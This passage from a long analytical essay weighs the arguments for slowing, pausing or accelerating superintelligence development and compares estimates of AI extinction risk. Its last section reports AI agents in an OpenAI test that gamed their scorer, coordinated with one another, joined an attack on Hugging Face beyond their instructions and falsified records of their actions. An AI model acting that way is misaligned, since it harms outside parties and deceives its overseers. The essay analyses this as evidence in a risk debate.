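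Still, the distinction between the two kinds of risk counts against some slowdowns. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies it to AI and points out that slower progress leaves the danger of each advance unchanged while adding months of living with risky systems. Slowing down therefore makes people safer only if someone uses the time for safety research. In one of Gan's scenarios, a developer puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development, which cuts the risk of permanently losing control of AI from 75% at full speed to 8%. These figures rest on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and on an assumption about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

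In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A positive rate could still be slower than today's, so the finding is a strong objection to stopping technology forever but a weaker one to taking longer to build superintelligence.

### The fear of falling behind

Rich societies may not spend money on safety if they fear each other. In a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people are.

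Others see that fear as a reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 essay that whoever gets superintelligence first could gain a decisive military and economic advantage. In *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, please!, James Pethokoukis connects the essay to the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a "world in chains", in which a global dictatorship uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. The argument is that one country's restraint would make things worse if it let a dictatorship take the lead.

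This argument requires only that losing the race be worse than winning it, so it can hold even if superintelligence is unsafe or bad for the country that builds it. Suppose the leading country could launch now with a 20% risk of extinction, or work for two more years and launch with a 12% risk. If a rival overtook it during those years, the rival would launch with a 25% risk. Waiting then lowers the risk of extinction unless the rival has more than about a 62% chance of overtaking. But someone who thinks the rival's victory would itself be an existential catastrophe should oppose waiting if that chance is above about 9%. Much of the disagreement about rivalry is therefore about how bad the rival's victory would be, as well as how likely it is.

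Even if the rival would never stop, the leader might be able to spend several months on safety work without losing first place. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. The leader could also protect its lead by slowing the rival down. Aschenbrenner wants AI companies to tighten their security so that China cannot steal their work, and he warns that racing through the final stages because of international competition would be extremely dangerous.

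Racing can also be a mistake for everyone involved. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, they race even though each should expect a net loss from reaching AGI. Each company in such a race may be right that the others will build AGI if it doesn't, but that is a reason to seek an agreement as well as to move faster.

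### Accelerationists since 2023

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a loose online movement that began in 2022 and calls for technology to advance as fast as possible. The best-known statement of similar ideas is a 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. He argued that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder" (reprinted in TechRadar). A Fortune (2023) commentary raised the concern that AI might also end lives. The charge of murder would apply at least as well to someone who rushed out an AI that killed people. Narrower AI might also help prevent the kinds of deaths the manifesto lists, such as those from car crashes and pandemics.

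By the start of 2026, some advocates of speed were relying more on arguments about risk. Pethokoukis, writing in early 2025, used Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model to argue that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) drew a similar lesson from the newer version of the model, saying that risk is "outrun" rather than "eliminated by waiting".

Both go further than the model does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their model is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since one of the main ways growth makes their model world safer is by bringing strict regulation sooner. They specifically distance themselves from Andreessen. Pethokoukis also acknowledges a contrary result from the economist Chad Jones, who finds that even enormous wealth might not justify a risk of extinction. Jones makes an exception if AI would help people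 live longer, which is close to Bostrom's argument.

By September 2026, the argument had become more hostile. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social media accounts that called AI safety a paid influence campaign and opposed regulating the technology. Johnston, a critic of the backlash, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting it. Their motives may justify suspicion, but they don't show whether the case for speed is right. That same month, *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defended a slowdown on accelerationist grounds with the line "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which echoes a military saying that careful work saves time by avoiding mistakes.

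Häggström counts Amodei among the accelerationists as well, because of his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He praises Amodei for describing the dangers of AI openly, but objects that Amodei still treats pushing ahead as the only option. He also thinks Amodei too easily dismisses the argument that an AI with almost any goal would want more resources. Amodei answers that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often such neat theories turn out wrong. Häggström replies that if working in a laboratory has taught Amodei why this theory fails, he should explain the details publicly.

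Häggström feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to go even faster. Amodei has since called for a slowdown, though not for a halt.

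## The case for waiting

Amodei's slowdown is one of several proposals between banning superintelligence and hurrying to build it. People who favor waiting think that humanity will know more later and that nobody can undo a launch that goes wrong. They disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some would let development continue and prepare society for whatever comes. Some economists would hold back a risky technology until people understand its harms better. Others would build almost to superintelligence and then stop while safety work catches up.

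### Watching and preparing

Waiting appeals most to people who doubt that AI will transform the world suddenly. Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to change society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow change, such as regulation, professional norms and the inertia of large organizations. They argue that many AI chief executives recognize the power but overlook the obstacles, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who also assume that superintelligence would overcome any obstacle. In their view, defenders of existing jobs and institutions tend to see only the obstacles.

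Kapoor and colleagues illustrate their position with medicine. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Skeptics answer that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but think skeptics should also consider that regulators might be able to make them faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

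If obstacles slow AI's spread, its harms should also spread gradually, and people would have time to notice and respond, so drastic action now would be premature. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet. For example, they argued that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. They preferred policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

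Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. If a terrorist wanted an AI model's help to design a virus, a well-aligned model would refuse, but the terrorist might find one without safeguards. Disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production would limit the harm whichever model the terrorist used, and would also help in a natural pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they treat alignment as only one of many defenses and call resilience the most neglected.

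These measures are worth having under almost any view of AI, but they protect best against disasters that leave most people alive and most institutions working. Better software security might contain a moderately capable AI that escaped human control, but nobody knows whether it would stop a superintelligence.

The argument from obstacles has a similar limit. Hospitals and courts adopt technology slowly because people have to approve it, retrain and change their routines. An AI that was trying to take control would not wait for approval. AI companies also face few of these obstacles when they use AI to improve AI, because the work happens on their own computers. Kapoor and colleagues therefore plan to keep testing whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, which the agents failed to do in the first round. Their confidence that there is still time depends partly on those results,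 which new models could change within months.

### What better information is worth

Economists have a more general argument for delay, which applies whenever a decision is irreversible and knowledge is growing. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made it in 1974 about environmental decisions. A developer who dams a wild valley cannot get it back. Waiting therefore has extra value, because the developer can still build the dam later and may learn in the meantime that the valley is worth more than the dam.

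An example with invented numbers illustrates how this might work for superintelligence. Suppose a successful launch is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and life without superintelligence is worth 70. The risk that a launch causes extinction is either 2% or 40%, and the two are equally likely. Researchers could run a test to find out which it is, but the delay itself would reduce the expected value by 2.

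| Choice | Value if the risk is 2% | Value if the risk is 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 98 | 60 | 79 |
| Never launch | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Wait, learn the risk, then decide | 96 | 68 | 82 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 96 | 58 | 77 |

Without more information, launching now is better than never launching, but waiting for a test that works is better still if the delay loses less than 5 points. If the test shows a 2% risk, humanity launches and gets 98, minus the loss from waiting. If it shows a 40% risk, humanity does not launch and keeps the 70 instead of taking a gamble worth 60. The test therefore improves the result by 10 points in half of cases, an average gain of 5.

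The test has value only because it could change the decision. If life without superintelligence were worth 50, launching would be better even at a 40% risk, so there would be no reason to run the test. Bostrom's figures are an extreme case. If 1,400 years of life count as 100, 40 years count as about 3, and only a test that might reveal a risk above 97% could change the choice between launching and never launching. A person who accepts those figures could still want to wait for safety work to lower the risk, but not just to measure it.

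Information can also be valuable to people who would otherwise want a ban. If life without superintelligence is worth 90, never launching is better than launching now, which is worth 79. But waiting for the test is worth 92, because there is a 50% chance of discovering that a launch is fairly safe. Someone who supports a conditional prohibition may be reasoning this way.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. Businesses adopt it sector by sector. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, so early adoption makes some of the damage irreversible. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. The best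 policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, starting where misuse would do the least harm. Without regulation, businesses adopt it too quickly because others bear much of the damage.

They find that society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. This goes against the common idea that a more promising technology deserves a faster rollout. A system that doubles in power every year offers larger benefits than one that doubles every decade, but mistakes with it also do more damage.

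The economist Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the conclusion depends on how people learn about harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they learn as time passes, regardless of how widely the technology is used. Gans considers the case where regulators discover harms mainly by seeing the technology in use, as doctors may notice a drug's rare side effect only after a million patients have taken it. A slow rollout then slows learning. Gans finds that this generally favors faster adoption, especially if people can stop using the technology when they discover a problem.

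The disagreement corresponds to the last two rows of the table. Waiting is worth 82 if researchers can learn the launch risk without launching, but 77 if they can learn it only by launching, in which case it would be better to launch right away. But neither model was built for extinction. Gans's regulators see a harm and respond to it, which they could not do if the harm killed them. His model is a good argument for using today's AI widely enough to discover its faults, but a much weaker one for launching superintelligence to see what happens. The problem with Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that ten years without a disaster from today's chatbots would be only weak evidence that superintelligence was safe.

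Waiting might also be harder to reverse than the table assumes. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI is advancing quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that a pause would probably scare them away. Restarting would be difficult, and progress would then depend on gradual improvements in computer chips. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this sort of worry hard to understand. Grace compares it to the fear of a person on fire who doesn't want to be put out in case they can never get warm again, and argues that people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is so valuable.

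Grace is more convincing about the very long run. Even an investment slump would leave behind the research and the chips, and a later generation could resume the work more cheaply. But a thirty-year slump, like a long ban, would end too late for many people now alive. In the example, waiting is still better than launching now if the chance that waiting leads to superintelligence never being built is below about 21%. wolajacy, who thinks a pause "probably equals an AI winter", would put that chance far higher.

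### Stopping just before the end

A late pause is meant to yield the most useful information for the shortest delay. Researchers could study a nearly finished system directly instead of guessing from weaker models, and patients would wait months longer for its benefits instead of decades. In Bostrom's phased model, a short pause of this kind is often best.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described how a last-minute pause might work on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026. Companies close to training a very dangerous model would wait at least a few months and move staff and computers from making AI more capable to making it safe. They could also use safer training methods that were two to ten times slower, which would normally be too expensive for a company in a race. Irving would also like governments to try for a longer international slowdown.

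He also thinks that a pause would sacrifice less than many people fear. Businesses have barely begun to learn how to use existing models, so the economy could keep benefiting from them for years even if companies trained no new ones. Irving admits that a pause would still mean giving up the greater benefits of stronger models. His point is more persuasive about economic growth than about medicine, since a person with an incurable disease may need a discovery that current models cannot make.

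The best-known call for the ability to pause is *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), in which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that automated AI research might make capabilities grow faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" the most advanced automated AI research.

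The letter's signatories want society to have "the option to buy time", which it currently lacks because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They do not say when anyone should use that option. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, although ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described it as a request to slow AI down.

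People who disagree about the launch risk can all support such a request, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. But pausing late is difficult in practice, because governments would need ways to verify that rivals had stopped, and they would have to prepare these well before the pause. A government that leaves the preparations until the last minute may be unable to stop.

In November 2026, Amodei suggested, more specifically, a waiting period after AI companies train a significantly more capable model. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, they could not use it to improve the abilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. Companies already use their models for routine parts of AI research, such as writing code that filters data. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous if a model one day built its successor with no human involvement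 or understanding, and the waiting period is meant to keep companies from going that far.

This proposal differs from a single late pause because a new wait begins after each big advance. Much development could continue during each wait, since people could keep improving AI themselves with help from older models. The proposal would mostly prevent each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next, and it would give researchers a regular opportunity to examine the newest model before relying on it.

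Anthropic has adopted a shorter version, with a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to the difficulty of balancing safety with pressure from investors. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will postpone it again if its safety and security work is not far enough along. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that companies can use extra time well, although the total does not show how many of the issues were serious or whether any were relevant to extinction risk.

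Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations remain before humans can no longer stop AI from taking control, the waits would gain 84 days in total, even if nobody made any progress during them. On the same assumption, Amodei's preferred wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks Anthropic should at least adopt the longer wait without requiring competitors to agree first.

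Häggström had earlier compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, when the only sensible thing was to stop. After reading the new proposal, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. His analogy also suggests a problem with late pauses in general, since stopping just before the edge requires knowing roughly where it is. Amodei, however, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks that careful training, close inspection and a willingness to hold models back can make the risk very small.

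Others think the time for a late pause has already come. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, possibly including an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause that lasts until alignment and security are much better. Such a pause could go on for years, but it would not end just because 90 days had passed. In the example, a wait that ends on schedule without anyone learning anything loses 2 points.

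### Evidence that comes too late

All of these plans depend on good information arriving in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) argues that it probably won't. Experts still disagree about the most basic questions of AI safety, and he does not expect them to reach agreement until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants to pause AI development now, despite the uncertainty.

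Part of his reasoning, he told Reed, is that all the available data come from systems that are still weaker than humans in important ways. He expects AI to change significantly when it becomes more capable than the people supervising it, and experiments on today's models may not show how. He saw good behavior in one area fail to carry over to another at DeepMind in about 2022, when he worked on a model called Sparrow. Researchers had trained Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems, though it still avoided racism in its factual answers.

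The researchers could see what Sparrow had done and retrain it. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Irving worries that with a superintelligence there would be no second attempt. Sparrow is only one old model, and he accepts that newer ones may generalize better. But the example shows why a long record of good behavior might offer little reassurance just before a launch, when AI was about to enter its least familiar conditions.

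If Irving is right, the test in the example might reveal nothing, and waiting would be worth 77 instead of 82. Waiting beats launching now only if the test has more than a 40% chance of working. Irving still opposes launching now because he thinks the risk is much higher than in the example. He puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%. At that risk, launching is worth 50 and life without superintelligence is worth 70, so it is better not to launch even if no more evidence ever arrives.

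His argument is most damaging to wait and see, because under that policy development continues unless someone finds a reason to stop it. Suppose there is a 50% chance of getting clear evidence before the launch. If the launch risk is either 2% or 40%, letting development continue is worth 81.5 on average. Stopping until there is proof of safety is worth 75, because it often leaves humanity without superintelligence needlessly. If the risk is instead either 2% or 98%, averaging 50%, stopping is still worth 75, but letting development continue is worth only 67, because half the time humanity launches without knowing which risk it faces. The choice between the policies therefore depends heavily on what happens if the evidence doesn't arrive in time.

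Supporters of wait and see can reply that some warnings have already arrived without a disaster on the scale that Irving fears. ABC7 reported that the employees' letter came after an extensive security incident at OpenAI. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving led many people to revise their forecasts, including some who had expected superintelligence to take much longer. Amodei changed his mind about the pace of development after seeing AI advance over the summer.

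Even an unreliable warning can be useful. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of cases when the launch risk is 40%, but also in 20% of cases when it is 2%. If the sign appears, the average risk is about 32%, which makes a launch worth slightly less than the 70 from holding back, so people should hold back. If no sign appears, the risk is about 10% and they should launch. Following this rule is worth 80.2 on average, compared with 79 for launching regardless. The warning is therefore useful if it appears during normal development, but it would not justify a delay that reduces the outcome's value by 2. If the sign were right only 70% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because launching would still be the better choice after people saw it.

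The warnings so far are fairly good evidence about the speed of AI progress, because people with different interests came to roughly the same view within days. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, which is roughly double the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic already had. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

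They disagree about what to do. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) noted that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. Faster progress may leave less time to find out whether the launch risk is closer to 2% or 40%, and it is not evidence for either figure.

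## How likely superintelligence is to cause human extinction

The examples so far use made-up launch risks from 2% to 98%, but real estimates vary almost as much. In September 2026, millions of people learned that some of the higher estimates come from the companies building AI.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed in a reply quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

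Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that some people thought Hubinger had blundered, while others suspected marketing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The writer Cal Newport recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away. But admitting that your company has no plan for controlling its product would be strange marketing, and similar estimates are years old. Geoffrey Hinton, who is not reported to have shares to sell in Anthropic's offering, puts the chance that AI causes extinction at 10–20%.

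According to Gaydio, Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low. His concern is a superintelligence that AI helps to build, so his estimate also depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive within ten years. A 10% chance of extinction implies a launch risk of 12.5% if he thinks superintelligence is 80% likely to arrive in that time, or 25% if he thinks it is 40% likely.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that superintelligence will cause human extinction. Someone at an AI company who says "10%" may mean little more than "I am very unsure, and this could go terribly wrong". Still, anyone who decides whether to launch superintelligence has to rely on some estimate, even if they never state it.

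### What the surveys measured

In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, not just AI. One respondent put extinction itself below 10%. People who think AI is safe rarely attend such summits, so the sample probably overstates how worried experts are overall. One critic also complained that the organizers had chosen attendees partly because they shared certain ideas, and had then shown them memos promoting those ideas.

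In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much broader group of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. When asked about the chance of extinction or "similarly severe and permanent disempowerment" within 100 years, they gave a mean answer of about 14%, according to Sizzltek's *P(doom)*. On a separate question about how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. These researchers know the technology well, but most have no special training in forecasting, and people who build AI may not like to think of it as deadly. They also answered three years ago, before AI began doing much of its own research.

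The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The experts gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

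The Forecasting Research Institute compared 89 experts with 80 superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. Hadshar's write-up of the AI results reports their estimates of an AI catastrophe, and the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their estimates of extinction from any cause. Before answering, participants could read a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. This may have drawn some of them toward that number.

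| Source | Date | Event | Time horizon | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, in Axios | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | Over 10% |
| Hinton, in Axios | Reported September 2026 | AI causes extinction | Not given | None | 10–20% |
| Irving | 2026 | Superintelligence kills everyone | No fixed date | Presumably, that someone builds it | About 50% |
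| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 100 years | None | Mean about 14% |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | Long run | Human-level AI exists | Median 5% |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median 10% |
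| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Slow AI progress by 2030 | Median 2% |
| Tournament, in Hadshar | 2022 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | None | Superforecasters 2.13%, experts 12% |
| Tournament, Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | None | Superforecasters 1%, experts 6% |

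Hubinger is far more pessimistic than the typical expert on the panel, although both gave a figure of 10%. The panel's figure was for a disaster that might leave almost 90% of people alive, covered the period to 2100 instead of Hubinger's ten years, and assumed rapid progress. Even with rapid progress, the panel gave such a disaster only a 1% chance by 2030. The safety leaders' mean was 34%, compared with 14% for the researchers. The safety leaders' median of 25% is not comparable with the researchers' mean, because a few very high answers can pull up a mean.

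Estimates of extinction are easily confused with estimates of other bad outcomes. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a 15% risk of catastrophe in its model of rivalry between countries. It bases this on a typical median of 5% for extinction, a finding that 38–51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and an older figure of 31% for outcomes that are "bad or extremely bad". The 15% may be a reasonable assumption for the model, but no group of researchers gave it as an estimate of extinction.

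MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, but "catastrophic" here includes much that falls far short of extinction.

### Why forecasters and safety researchers disagree

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them argue for eight weeks. At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap is wider than it would be between typical experts and forecasters, but it is striking that eight weeks of argument did not close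 it.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important areas. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years.

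The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that humans, a more intelligent species, wiped out many large mammals when they arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. The skeptics thought such arguments had predicted the future poorly and said they would be more impressed by real demonstrations, such as an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

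Selection further widens the gap between experts and superforecasters, because people often become AI safety researchers when they already think the risk is high. One commenter on the study added that these researchers have a personal reason to keep thinking so, since it would make their work some of the most important in history, while a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. Superforecasters are less worried than experts about unprecedented disasters, but more worried about disasters of a familiar size. In the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert.

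Forecasters in the 2022 tournament have a poor record on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked their predictions against later events. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

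Over all 38 questions with known answers, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and short-run accuracy was unrelated to views on long-term risk, so the results don't show which group is right about extinction. They do weaken one of the skeptics' reasons for giving extinction by 2100 such a low probability, which was that AI would take centuries to become the dominant force. Someone who accepts the rest of their reasoning should now put the risk this century higher than the skeptics did, although perhaps still well below 20%.

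### Building an estimate from steps

Instead of picking a number for the whole question, people can break it into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, do this by listing four main ways for humanity to survive:

- Scientific barriers stop researchers from building extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans it.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
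- Some AI systems have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. To estimate the chance of that, a person decides how likely each one is to work if the ones before it have failed. Someone who puts most hope in giving AI the right goals might choose 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%. The chances of failure are then 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, so the chance of destruction is:

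0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%

This figure is not a launch risk, because the first two steps concern whether anyone builds extremely powerful AI at all. If somebody does, only the last two steps matter, and the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. That chance covers the next few thousand years, and only some of those cases would be extinction, because Cappelen and colleagues also count a drastic, lasting fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, has guessed that about a quarter of AI takeovers would lead to extinction. A takeover is not quite the same as destruction in Cappelen and colleagues' sense, but if a quarter is about right here too, the launch risk is about 7.5%.

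Small differences in the probability of each step produce large differences in the overall risk. A pessimist who gives each of the four ways of surviving a 10% chance gets a 66% chance of destruction, while an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist is too confident. Even if there is an 80% chance that barriers or a ban prevent extremely powerful AI, keeping the overall risk at or below 5% would require the AI's good goals or good oversight to prevent destruction in at least 75% of the remaining cases. They see serious obstacles to both, because people and AI may compete for resources, and oversight would have to keep working for thousands of years against systems that keep getting stronger.

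Critics reply that the paper does not show that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. Countries, for instance, can deter one another from war. Cappelen and colleagues answer that humans may be unable to deter something far more powerful than they are, and that over thousands of years even countries might cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

The method's main weakness is that the steps depend on one another. If developers give AI the wrong goals because they are in a hurry, they will probably neglect oversight too, so anyone who estimates the last step without considering why the third failed will underestimate the risk. The estimate will be too high if the list leaves out a way to survive. The way the argument is presented also affects people's answers, because readers look for flaws in whichever account they are given, whether it is Yudkowsky and Soares's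 account of how humanity would die or Cappelen and colleagues' account of how it would survive. A careful reader should try both approaches and distrust the estimates if they are far apart.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

Killing every human is much harder than defeating humanity. The 2022 tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction, and even that would require killing all but about one person in 1.7 million. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave 830,000 survivors.

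In a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues consider extinction by a hostile AI very unlikely. They argue that one species usually wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that none of these fits AI. AI cannot hunt people, and it needs them to mine metals, make chips and keep power stations running. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and want to keep people alive. It could do without them only if the whole economy were automated, which would take a long time and give people many chances to step in. Governments could also refuse to let AI control weapons of mass destruction.

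The obvious reply is that an AI that needs people today has a reason to wait until robots can do the work, but no reason to protect people after that. Companies already want to automate as much of the economy as they can, so people may welcome each step as progress rather than see it as a warning. The history that Richards and colleagues cite also counts partly against their argument. They mention that plants changed the atmosphere in the Late Devonian and probably helped to kill many species more intelligent than themselves, without hostile intentions or hunting. The runaway industry that MIRI imagines would do the same thing much faster.

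People might also contribute to an extinction caused by AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides disasters into five kinds, according to whether a state, an institution, an individual, an AI or nobody intends them. Preventing an AI from turning against humanity would address only one of these five kinds. However, the paper's scenarios include some in which "almost all" humans die, so they don't show that the last survivors would die too.

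Those survivors might be easier to kill slowly, since an AI in permanent control could take centuries. Greenblatt's estimate covers the 300 years after a takeover. But the AI would still need some reason to kill them, or to use up the land and air they depended on, and a few thousand people on remote islands would be no threat to it.

The skeptics are therefore more convincing about extinction than about loss of control. In the earlier example with a 30% chance of a permanent AI takeover, the launch risk was 15% because half of takeovers ended in extinction. If only a tenth did, the launch risk would fall to 3%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe would not change.

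### What the misbehavior of AI agents shows

The skeptics in the 2023 debate wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behavior. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, which helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, came close to providing one. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated program scored their work so that they could fool it.

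The incident supports parts of the case for extinction. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve their tasks honestly, but many pursued a passing score by other means, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. The agents joined the attack even though they realized it was unethical and outside their instructions, and some tried to falsify records of their actions. More than 90% of the agents using the main message board during the attack soon took part, although Kraus had suggested that other AI agents might resist a takeover.

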